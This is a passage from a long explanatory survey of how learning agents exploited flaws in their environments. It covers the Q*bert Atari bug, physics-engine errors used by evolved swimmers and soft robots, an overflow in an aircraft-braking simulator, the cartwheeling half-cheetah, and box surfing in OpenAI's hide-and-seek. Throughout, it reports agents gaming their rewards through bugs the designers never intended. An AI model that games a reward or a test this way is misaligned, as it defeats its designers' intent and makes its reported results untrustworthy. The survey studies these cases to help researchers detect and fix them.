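standard deviation = (X − R) √(q(1 − q))

The paper does not list the individual scores, but eight episodes at 975,000 and 22 at 4,000 would give a mean of 262,933 and a standard deviation of about 429,000, both within 1 per cent of the reported figures. A score of 4,000 is plausible because colouring all 21 cubes of the Atari pyramid and collecting the bonus earns 3,625 points. A player who then died early in the second round would finish with about 4,000.

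Almost certainly no episode scored close to the reported mean of 263,000. If one of the eight successful episodes had, the other seven would have needed to average about 1.08 million to produce that mean, and the paper reports that the exploit yields just under a million. The mean is a fair estimate of the policy's average score over many episodes, but a poor predictor of its score in the next one. The median, about 4,000, describes the usual outcome but does not reflect the exploit at all.

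A mean like this is also unstable. One more success among the 30 episodes would have raised it by about 32,000, more than the entire previous record. It would have been about 198,000 with six successes instead of eight, and about 328,000 with ten. Luck in the choice of openings could easily make that much difference.

Which algorithm did better depends on how the scores are summarised. The mean score of the canonical strategy's best run is 20 times that of OpenAI's best run. But OpenAI's policy scored 12,775 every time, so if the canonical run's low scores were around 4,000, OpenAI's score was higher than 22 of that run's 30 scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues checked their results with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. On these numbers, that test would favour OpenAI's policy.

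Someone who has only a published mean and spread can still spot this pattern. When the ordinary scores are tiny compared with the exploit, the formulas above give approximately

q ≈ 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

For 263,242 ± 433,050 this comes to 0.27, or eight episodes in 30, and the calculation requires no knowledge of what the agent did. The estimate is valid only if the scores fall into two groups, which a list of individual scores would show. Small samples are less helpful. During training the team tested the current policy with two episodes per iteration, and a policy like this one would score low in both 54 per cent of the time.

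### A fault in the game or in the emulator

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why the game fails to advance. The bug could have been in the cartridge or the emulator. Several players on AtariAge suspected the emulator. One had played the game heavily in the 1980s and never seen anything like it, and another tried but could not reproduce it. A user called stephena thought the researchers' software used an old version of Stella, from around the 3.x series.

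Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers were unaware of the bug, but note that those developers had made a different version, which makes their unawareness much less surprising. The BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade machine. He thought the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same, but said he was not familiar with the Atari version's code. The online catalogue Arcade History credits the Atari version to Dave Hampton, and none of these accounts includes a comment from him.

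People with consoles provided better evidence. In March 2018, about four weeks after the story broke, a user called gsampson35 announced in mckafka99's thread that the bug had been found, and later linked to a video of it on a real console. To trigger the bug, the player followed the agent's route around the pyramid, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. The player could then hop around only on the bottom two rows.

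Atari Compendium, a reference site for the console's games, now lists the "glitched pyramid" as a bug. Its entry adds details that someone must have learned by playing. The player can climb higher by jumping when the cube underneath is blue, and can escape by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left, which brings up garbled graphics and resets the round. The entry credits the three Freiburg researchers, Scott Stilphen and Glen Sampson, who is presumably the forum user gsampson35.

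Some players believe they saw the bug long before any agent did. FujiSkunk recalled triggering it fairly often by tugging on the joystick while the game counted the end-of-level bonus, usually falling off the pyramid before noticing any extra points. In another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), Mr SQL remembered seeing the same mode once on a real console. These are memories of a game from decades earlier, prompted by a video. If they are right, the BBC was wrong to report that no human player was believed to have found the trick, and the agent's achievement was to find a repeatable way of triggering it and use it to score points.

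The flaw is therefore most likely in the game, and the emulator reproduced it faithfully. A faulty emulator cannot explain why the blinking pyramid also appears on a real console. Nobody appears to have played the agent's exact inputs into a console and compared the two frame by frame. Some doubt remains because the console reports come from hobbyists describing their own results, though they have a video and a consistent description.

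The cause inside the program is less certain. In July 2020 a user called ChildOfCv studied the game's code and proposed this explanation in LS650's thread. The end-of-level bonus runs on a countdown timer, which is stored in the console's memory immediately after a list of horizontal positions, with one entry for each row of the pyramid below the top. Coily normally moves one cube at a time, but if the level ends at the wrong moment in his animation, he chooses a destination twice and moves two cubes.

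In the agent's game, the level ended with the player on the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would have taken Coily to row seven, but the pyramid has only six rows. The program would then look for row seven's entry in the list, go one place too far and write Coily's position over the timer. While this continued, the timer could not reach zero and the level could not end.

This would explain why Coily vanishes from the screen in the glitch but can still be heard, since he would be below the pyramid. It also fits FujiSkunk's independent observation that Coily seemed to need to be on the board when the level ended. It would explain the 22 failures too, since a slightly different opening could leave Coily on another cube or at another point in his animation, and sticky actions would presumably disturb the timing further. The timing can't be too strict, though, if a person can manage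 it by hand.

ChildOfCv called this explanation just a theory and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that shows the contents of memory. Someone could test the theory by triggering the blinking pyramid in an emulator that does, and checking whether Coily's position keeps overwriting the timer at $D0.

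## Physics-engine errors exploited in simulated locomotion

It took several hobbyists and a real console to show that the Q*bert bug was probably in the game itself. Errors are easier to identify with a simulated walker or swimmer, because its motion can be checked against the laws of physics. If a body gains more energy than its muscles, motors and gravity can supply, the simulation is wrong. Most of these errors arise because a physics engine advances time in discrete steps and detects collisions late.

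### How a physics engine moves a body

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every body part. To advance the simulation by a short interval, the time step Δt, it typically does four things:

1. Add up the forces on each part, such as gravity, motors and drag.
2. Check which parts touch or overlap something.
3. Work out contact forces that keep the parts from sinking into one another or into the ground.
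4. Update all velocities and positions, usually as if the forces stayed constant for the whole step.

Physics time steps can be coarse. The four-legged robot model in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) runs at 200 physics steps a second, and its policy chooses an action every fourth step. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, generally used only 20 steps a second for their evolved creatures.

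Real forces change during a time step. A spring pulls a weight less strongly as the weight returns to its resting position, but a simple engine applies the initial pull for the whole step.

Contacts also cause errors, because a simple engine checks for overlaps only at the end of each time step. At 20 steps a second, a foot moving at 2 metres a second can be 10 centimetres into the ground before the engine detects it. The engine then has to move the foot out. One method treats the overlap as a compressed spring that pushes back. Another solves for the forces at all joints and contacts together, but the solver may fail to find a solution, and the resulting velocities can be nonsense.

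### How Euler's method creates energy

The simplest rule for updating velocities and positions is the explicit Euler method. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x measured from its resting point and velocity v. Its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is larger the faster the weight swings. One step of the method gives

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x², and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. After one Euler step, two terms in the new energy cancel (−2ω²xvΔt from the velocity and +2ω²xvΔt from the position), which leaves

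v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + ω²Δt²)(v² + ω²x²)

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt², wherever the weight is. With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01 seconds, the factor is only 1.01, but after 100 steps, or one simulated second, the weight has about 2.7 times its initial energy.

Fast movements are much worse, because ω is squared. The table gives the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

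| ω | Swings per second | Δt = 0.01 s | Δt = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 2.8 million | 4.9 |

A tester who watched the slow spring for a second would see nothing wrong, but an optimiser that rewards speed tends to move towards the cases in the bottom rows of the table.

A step ten times shorter needs about ten times as much computation, but other remedies need less. If the engine updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position, the energy in the ω = 10 example fluctuates by up to about 10 per cent but does not build up. The classic fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, would lose only about a millionth of the energy in a second.

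### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

A simulated creature that gains energy from numerical error still needs something to push against in order to travel. In simulated water, a limb that gains speed from the error pushes harder against the water, and the creature moves as if it had stronger muscles. In empty space, the creature would only shake harder, unless the engine also computed momentum incorrectly.

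In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When he selected creatures for swimming, some evolved to exploit the method's errors by twitching small body parts very quickly, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Small parts presumably work well for this because a light part on a given spring or muscle can oscillate at a higher frequency than a heavy one.

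When Sims selected simulated creatures for jumping, they evolved to exploit an error in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Random movement might seldom produce that contact, and a robot with a fixed body might never be able to make it. But Sims was evolving the creatures' bodies as well as their behaviour, so a lineage could inherit a shape in which the corners met easily.

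Lehman and colleagues do not describe how Sims diagnosed either error, though impossible speeds and grasshopper-like leaps are easy to see in an animation. Sims fixed both problems, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. His published system used a fourth-order method with an adjustable time step, which it shortened to keep parts from sinking too far into each other.

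A strange gait can evolve even when the physics is correct. On land, Sims scored creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to keep going. A real tower would also fall, turning its potential energy into motion, so a more accurate engine would not have prevented this. Sims instead changed the test, letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

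### Explosions in a commercial engine

Sims wrote physics code specially for his system, but Taylor and Massey rebuilt it around 1999 with a commercial engine, MathEngine, on ordinary PCs. They tried to limit the forces on the joints, but creatures still sometimes evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle at the step size they used. Numerical errors then accumulated until the solver failed and the body parts flew off in random directions.

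Taylor and Massey describe the step size as a compromise between stability and running time. A typical run tested a population of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations and took four to eight hours. If physics took up most of that time, a step ten times shorter would have lengthened the run to between 40 and 80 hours.

The researchers kept the long time step and screened the creatures for simulation errors. The engine issued warnings when a simulation was close to failing, so they counted the warnings for each creature and aborted any simulation that exceeded a threshold. They also checked for signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities. These checks catch dramatic failures, but a creature that gained a little energy at every step without causing many warnings could presumably still pass.

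Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in other engines too, and thought an evolutionary search would "almost inevitably" run into them. Their engines are long out of date, but the trade-off between step size and speed remains.

### Creatures that set their own time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells, in a simulator that adjusted its time step automatically. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used the number of cells to estimate how unstable a robot would be. It saved computation by taking longer steps for robots with fewer cells.

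The simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so evolution could make the simulation less accurate by shrinking the creatures. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells out with a corrective force. These pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

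An invented example shows where the energy comes from. Suppose a cell with a mass of 1 kilogram comes down at 1 metre a second, and the engine treats overlap with the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the cell can be 1 centimetre deep before the engine registers any contact. A spring compressed that far holds

½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules

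A cell landing on a real spring would lose 0.5 joules of kinetic energy compressing it. The simulated cell has not slowed down, so it keeps its 0.5 joules and gains another 0.5 as it rebounds. Even if the engine calculated everything after the first contact exactly, the cell would leave the ground at 1.4 metres a second.

The free energy depends on the square of the depth, so a time step of 0.001 seconds would give the cell at most an extra 1 per cent. The full centimetre is a worst case, because a cell normally reaches the ground partway through a time step. Selection would favour creatures whose rhythm happened to bring them down when the energy gain was large.

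According to Lehman and colleagues, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, which takes energy out of the bounce. It also raised the minimum size of a creature and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration. Only the last change deals directly with the faulty rule. A minimum size prevents the behavior that had evolved, but a larger creature could still exploit the same rule in another way.

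### A loophole in a force calculation

A physics error need not build up over many steps. Feldt's aircraft-braking program rewarded controllers for producing a force too large for the computer to store. The error occurred in the calculation for the moment when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. If a program stores a force in a counter that can hold values up to 65,535, for example, a force of 65,536 becomes zero and a force of 70,000 becomes 4,464. A controller that brakes slightly harder can therefore go from a terrible score to an excellent one.

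The search probably succeeded so quickly because it needed only very hard braking to trigger the flaw, rather than a long or delicate sequence of actions. That speed also led Feldt to discover the flaw. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Someone who had expected an easy problem might have accepted the results.

A larger number format would have helped, as would a check that stopped the run on overflow. Shorter time steps would not have, because the engine would still have stored the force in a format too small to hold it. Lehman and colleagues do not report which repair Feldt made, but they say the experience led him to propose using evolution to test software, in work that later counted among the foundations of search-based software engineering.

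A modern floating-point result that is too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over, and further calculations with it often produce "not a number". An engine can check for these values and raise an alarm.

### The cartwheeling half-cheetah

MuJoCo, a physics engine long used in reinforcement-learning research, has such an alarm, and a running task called HalfCheetah set it off. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged figure with six joint motors, and its reward is essentially its forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how much a learning algorithm improves if software, instead of a human expert, chooses its settings. They were not looking for simulator bugs.

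The algorithm, PETS, models the simulator by training several neural networks to predict what will happen next in MuJoCo. It tries out candidate actions on those networks, carries out the most promising ones in MuJoCo and retrains the networks on the results. Each run in HalfCheetah consisted of 300 trials of 1,000 steps. If PETS exploited a mistake in its networks, the next trial would tend to correct it, but a mistake in MuJoCo would remain because the networks are trained to match MuJoCo.

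Settings tuned by software raised the half-cheetah's score to roughly ten times what the expert's settings had achieved. Some agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running, and their speed eventually caused a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, reproduces MuJoCo's warning that an acceleration had become infinite, invalid or huge and that "the simulation is unstable".

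During tuning, agents discovered the cartwheel by stumbling. Lambert and colleagues explain that an agent that stumbles and flips over can turn the fall into a cartwheel, and a chain of cartwheels builds up far more speed than running, although stumbling lowers the reward at first. One of the tuning methods, population-based training, trains many agents side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. The five best agents trained this way reached average scores of around 50,000.

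A variant of the method let agents return to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to explore the possible settings better. When they used it to tune the planning part of PETS, no agent learned the cartwheel exploit, because the backtracking replaced stumbling agents with better runners before any of them could make use of a fall. The agents reliably learned to run fast, as the task's designers had wanted, and most ended with scores of around 10,000.

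### Was the speed a numerical error?

A cartwheel is physically possible and the reward doesn't forbid it, but the designer's task was to run. It is harder to tell whether the cartwheel's speed also depended on errors in MuJoCo. Zhang and colleagues write in their main text that cartwheeling builds up speed and that some runs become so fast that the simulator breaks, but in a caption they write that the algorithm discovered a bug that lets the forward speed rise to infinity.

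Rough arithmetic makes it plausible that numerical error contributed to the score. A score of 50,000 over 1,000 steps is 50 per step. If the reward is speed in metres per second, the half-cheetah was travelling at 180 kilometres an hour. A wheel with a radius of half a metre, roughly the half-cheetah's size, would have to turn at 100 radians a second to roll that fast. The standard HalfCheetah uses a time step of 0.01 seconds, so a body rolling at that rate would turn about 57 degrees per step. The engine is unlikely to simulate contacts accurately when the body moves that far between updates.

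The early gains may still have been real, since the motors could have produced the figure's acceleration for some time before the errors became the main source. Replaying the policy with a much shorter time step would help to settle the question. If the speed collapsed, the gait had depended on the errors. Comparing the work done by the motors with the energy the body gained would be a more direct test.

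Agents in HalfCheetah earned their reward from speed, whereas in Feldt's program the overflow itself produced the perfect score. Some HalfCheetah agents stopped training when the overflow occurred, and the researchers cut off their learning curves once a third of the population had stopped. An agent would therefore do best to go as fast as it could without crashing the simulator, and its run would then contain no warning.

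Lambert and colleagues took the result as a reason to replace the benchmark. They argue that the best algorithms were already close to the limit of realistic behaviour in MuJoCo, and that years of competition for higher scores had left the field open to being gamed. If they are right about the limit, a new record in such a task is suspicious, and someone should watch the recording before the record is accepted.

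### Legged robots and fast simulators

Exploits like the cartwheel may matter beyond toy figures. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make controllers for walking robots. The trained policy typically outputs a target position for each joint, and a motor controller converts the targets into torques for the physics engine. The motor controller pulls each joint towards its target much like a spring, so a stiff controller on a light limb produces the fast oscillations that are hardest to simulate.

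Many of these simulators run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. Suppose 4,000 simulated robots run only at real-time speed, in 20-second episodes. They complete 720,000 episodes an hour, enough for about an even chance of encountering a flaw that occurs once in a million episodes.

Faster simulation can also be less accurate. The *Booster Gym* (2025) framework trains humanoid robots in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, even though the simulator's physics engine, PhysX, estimates contact forces less accurately and does not support closed-loop linkages. The researchers tried to limit the effect of these weaknesses through their design and evaluated policies in a more precise simulator.

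Testing a policy in a second simulator is much cheaper than testing it on a robot, and it can show that the policy depends on one engine. *PolySim* (2025) reports several such tests for humanoid policies. A policy trained only in the simulator Genesis succeeded in about 12 per cent of its tests in MuJoCo. Another, trained in both Isaac Gym and Genesis, succeeded every time in Isaac Gym and 83 per cent of the time in Isaac Sim, which was not used in its training.

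The 12 per cent figure does not show that the policy exploited a bug in Genesis, because two engines can both be reasonable approximations and still differ in how a foot slips or how quickly a joint responds. A policy trained in one may fall over in the other. A policy that passes the test may still exploit an error, because two engines can share a weakness, such as a long time step.

Some researchers now replace the hand-written engine with a neural network trained on recorded motion. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that choosing the network that best predicts the recordings was unreliable for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The researchers trained policies inside many learned simulators and tested them in a separate physics model they had built by hand. Every simulator they had trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still.

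Ranking the simulators by prediction error one step and eight steps ahead partly reversed their order of usefulness for training walking policies. Running an existing walking policy inside each simulator better predicted which ones would produce policies that walk.

One possible reason is that the recordings contain ordinary movement, whereas a policy in training also visits unusual states, where training for high scores tends to select behaviour that benefits from the simulator's errors. The results don't establish this, since a policy can also fail to learn to walk in a simulator with no exploitable errors. The hand-built model is also only a stand-in for a robot, although the existing policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in that model.

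### Real robots as a test

A real robot cannot draw energy from an integration error or bounce off an undetected overlap, so a gait that relies on either will fail on hardware or at least be much slower. Nathan Lambert similarly writes in his essay on Interconnects that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviours. That difference stops them from working on the robot, but training has still produced a useless gait, and one that twitches its joints violently could damage the machine.

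Failure on hardware is much weaker evidence that a policy exploited a simulator error than it seems, because policies that exploit no such error also fail. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) attributes the difficulty of transfer mainly to real motor behaviour and communication delays. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds wrong estimates of a robot's mass distribution and simulators that treat motors as perfect sources of torque. Small errors in friction or ground stiffness can also upset the timing of an otherwise working gait.

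Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 policies rely on impossible physics and all 10 fail on the robot. If 40 per cent of the other 90 also fail, there are 46 failures, and only about one in five involves an exploit. At similar rates, an engineer who looked for a physics bug after every failure would usually be looking for the wrong cause.

Success on a physical robot is more informative than failure. If the robot walks as fast as the simulated one and uses no more energy, the gait cannot depend much on energy that the simulator adds by mistake. Staying upright is weaker evidence, since a policy might get a tenth of its simulated speed from a contact error and still walk without it. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training, makes success on hardware more likely but does not make a failure easier to explain.

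It helps to measure forces as well as watch whether the robot falls. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares the force between the ground and the right rear foot in simulation and on a real four-legged robot, throughout the cycle, as the robot pitches up and down on the spot under a learned policy. The experiments changed only the simulator's model of the legs and how much it was randomised, and kept the rewards, network and training settings the same.

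They were studying leg mechanics, but the same comparison could help identify an exploit. If the simulated ground pushes much harder than the real ground just as the foot sinks into it, the contact calculation is the likely cause. If the forces match but the robot still falls, the cause is more likely something else, such as a delay in the motors.

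## Box surfing and other exploits in hide-and-seek

Unlike the half-cheetah, which ran alone at a fixed task, each team in hide-and-seek has a task that depends on what the other team has learned. A trick can therefore be useless for hundreds of millions of games and then become the best move. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players at this game to see whether competition alone would lead them to use objects as tools, and it did. The seekers began riding around on boxes long after the researchers thought the players had run out of new strategies.

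### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for the half-cheetah. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and fixed walls whose layout varies. The agents are spheres. At every step an agent can push itself in some direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place. A grabbed object stays bound to the agent until the agent lets go. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

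An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. If this applies at every step spent there, as seems likely, hiding that far out scores worse than being seen inside the square, because being hidden instead of seen is worth only 2 points a step.

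The agents train by self-play, learning by playing against one another, so whenever the hiders improve, the seekers face a harder game, and vice versa. All the agents use the same neural network, but each acts on its own observations and memory.

### Six stages

The table shows roughly when each new strategy appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from Baker and colleagues.

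| Strategy | Total episodes | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | Hiders run away and seekers follow |
| Forts | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
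| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had reasonably expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp and a locked ramp at the edge of the area is far from the fort. But a seeker can still climb a locked ramp, and it can bring a box to the ramp.

With the default settings, training took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. No new strategy appeared in the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and surfing, which would have taken nearly three more days at that speed. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the whole experiment took about five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel. A team with a smaller budget could easily have stopped after the fourth stage and described a game without surfing. *SRL* (2023), which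 presents a system for training on thousands of processor cores, lists only four stages for the same environment, ending with locked ramps.

Agents also didn't learn to surf when Baker and colleagues made the game less varied. With random walls, even one-against-one games went through all six stages. Without walls, games between teams of one to three agents reached only four stages, and one-against-one games reached only two. Nothing suggests that the researchers changed the rules of movement in these versions, so surfing was presumably still possible. The absence of surfing in a training run is therefore weak evidence that the environment prevents it.

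The same caution applies to a recent repeat of the experiment with a pretrained model, which starts with some knowledge of ramps and walls. In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one hider and one seeker write short programs to control their movements and keep notes between rounds of five games. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10. The paper reports no surfing, but ten rounds are only 50 games, and the agents' programs may not give them the same control over forces.

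### How a seeker moves the box it stands on

A person who stands on a crate and tugs at it does not travel across the room. Suppose the person pushes their own body forwards with a horizontal force F. They can only do this by pushing something else backwards, and the only thing within reach is the crate. The forces on the person and the crate are then

F + (−F) = 0

so the two together go nowhere, apart from whatever someone can gain by jerking the crate against the friction of the floor.

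In hide-and-seek, the movement action applies F to the agent and no opposite force to anything. It works whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent merely stood on the box, it would tend to slide off. But a grab binds the agent to the box, so the force moves both. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and friction with the floor is f, then once the box is sliding they accelerate together at

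(F − f) / (m + M)

The simulator moves an agent by applying a force to it, without applying an opposite force to whatever it stands on. A real walker moves forward by pushing the floor backwards, but because the floor is fixed, leaving out that backward push makes no difference. The shortcut gives a wrong result only when the agent stands on something that can move, such as a box.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, calls surfing a bug in the physics simulator. However, the explanation it quotes from OpenAI's post about the experiment points to the way the agents apply force to themselves. The simulator, MuJoCo, appears to have correctly calculated the result of an instruction to push a sphere. The error was in the instruction, which is part of the interface between the agents and their world.

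Box surfing would stop if the environment applied the opposite force to whatever the agent stands on, and ordinary walking would not change. Preventing agents from grabbing a box underneath them would also work, though the opposite force would still be missing. A shorter time step, which would have helped with Sims's twitching swimmers, would not stop surfing. Neither would a rule that agents can push themselves only while touching a surface, because a surfer is touching the top of the box.

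### Is surfing a flaw?

By physical law it is. The agent and the box gain momentum that nothing else loses, and no real seeker could copy the ride.

Box surfing is probably also a flaw by the designers' own rules. In their paper, Baker and his colleagues list it among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and call such behaviours unwanted. They also count it as one of the six stages that the abstract presents as the main result. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing and found it exciting, which is consistent with thinking that it relied on their own mistake.

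The comparison with an original machine does not apply, because the game does not imitate one.

It is harder to judge whether surfing fulfills the designer's task. Seekers are rewarded for finding hiders, and a surfing seeker finds them, so by that standard there is no flaw. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers also wanted strategies that a person might try and that do not exploit the physics engine. By this broader standard, surfing is partly a success, because fetching a box, placing it beside a ramp and climbing onto it is sensible tool use, and only the ride is impossible. But the reward is the clearest statement of the task from before the agents were trained, and it does not specify how a seeker should travel.

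A researcher studying competition could leave box surfing in the game, but one who plans to transfer the seekers' skills to robots would have to remove it.

### Running away and misusing ramps

In early versions of the game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall, then ran backwards forever with the wall between themselves and the seekers, and so always won. According to a caption from OpenAI's post, reproduced in Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". Both accounts could be right, since a strategy that agents seldom discover may still win every time they use it.

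Running away does not violate the laws of physics, but the designers intended everyone to stay within a limited area. The early version did not enforce this, so the team added outer walls and the penalty for leaving.

In one of two other exploits involving ramps, hiders learned to push a ramp into the corner of the play area at an angle that forced it through the wall, where seekers couldn't use it. OpenAI attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics, so unlike surfing, it is a physics-engine error. The cause is probably late or faulty collision handling, similar to what bounced Cheney's soft robots across the ground.

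As the paper describes it, the main game's penalty would not have discouraged this, because it applies to agents that leave the area and not to objects. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects out of the area. They do not say whether the vanishing ramps were the reason.

In a September 2019 post that The Sociable reproduces, OpenAI says that seekers can launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Without measurements, it is hard to tell whether this is a simulator bug. A real ramp also turns forward speed into height, up to v²/2g for a body that coasts up it at speed v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 3 metres a second, that is about 46 centimetres. A higher jump would need extra energy, which could come partly from the seeker's own pushing force and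 partly from an error in the contact calculation.

### What the opponent fixes

Competition gave the seekers a reason to learn box surfing. While they could still drag a ramp to the fort, riding there on a box would have been a slow way to get in. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, surfing was the only way in that any seeker had found. By then the seekers already knew how to move objects and climb ramps, so they had less to discover than an untrained agent would.

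Competition also led the hiders to counter box surfing by locking the boxes. Agents could still push themselves in mid-air, so the exploit would return if a box were left unlocked. Someone who watched only the final agents might see no surfing and wrongly conclude that the environment was sound.

Locking the boxes was only a partial defence. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box. Teams of three locked only 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider.

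The seekers had no action that could counter two of the exploits. They could not stop hiders from running away behind a shield, because they could not move until the hiders had a long lead, so the researchers had to change the game. They also could not retrieve a ramp from outside the walls. The launching trick may have been easier for hiders to resist, because locking the ramps far away prevents it and also stops seekers from setting a ramp against a wall of the fort.

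The opponent also needs a reason to counter an exploit. The main hide-and-seek game is close to the best case, since any exploit that raises one team's score lowers the other's. If both sides benefit from a flaw, neither has an incentive to stop the other. Burda and colleagues' two curiosity-driven Pong players, which were not playing for points, kept up their rallies until the game stopped responding.

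One variant of hide-and-seek shows that penalties set by the designer also have limits. Hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The rules let hiders push players who could not resist, so this exploit involved no physics error.

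The researchers tried this variant with different penalties for hiders that went close to the outer wall. The penalties were meant to keep hiders near the food, but they also discouraged hiders from pushing seekers into corners. The table gives the amount of training before the trapping strategy appeared.

| Penalty near the wall | Training samples | How the hiders behaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
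| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the penalty began |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each stricter penalty doubled the training needed, but none prevented the strategy. When a penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders learned to use a box as a pole.

### Competition compared with curiosity

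Baker and colleagues also trained agents that had no game to play and received a reward only for novelty. The program counted how often the agents had been in each state and paid

0.1 / √N

for a state visited N times. The first visit was worth 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01.

The result depended heavily on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved a lot and pushed the boxes around. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, movement fell, especially of the boxes. Movement was also low when one to three agents received rewards for novelty in everything they could observe. Another curiosity method, based on prediction errors, did only slightly better with these full observations.

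A likely reason is that a longer description makes new states too easy to reach. The researchers divided each number into 30 ranges. A box's position takes two numbers, which gives 900 combinations, and the agent has to move the box to reach a new one. If rotation adds one number and velocity adds two, there are 24.3 million combinations, and almost any nudge produces a new state. When the description includes the agent itself, it can find new states without touching a box. The researchers' program compressed the descriptions before counting, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

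OpenAI concludes that, as environments become more complex, competition will be a better source than curiosity of skills that people recognise as useful. The comparison is less informative about exploits, because the researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved and did not count exploits. For four of the five later skill tests, they also trained the curious agents without ramps, which would have made surfing impossible.

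Still, the difference in incentives probably matters. An agent rewarded for putting boxes in new places can drag them along the floor and gains nothing extra by riding on one, whereas a seeker outside a locked fort gains up to 2 points for every remaining step if it gets in.

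## Go-Explore: restoring saved states and the treasure-room bug

In hide-and-seek, every game starts from the beginning, so a seeker has to repeat many correct moves before it can try anything new. Go-Explore, a program by Ecoffet and colleagues, avoids this by saving the emulator's complete state when it reaches somewhere new and loading that state later.

Go-Explore also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that keeps the player in a room where treasure keeps appearing. The researchers had deliberately given the program the ability to load saved states, so that was not something the search discovered. The bug was in the game itself, and a search that never loaded a saved state could have found it too.

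### Cells and the archive

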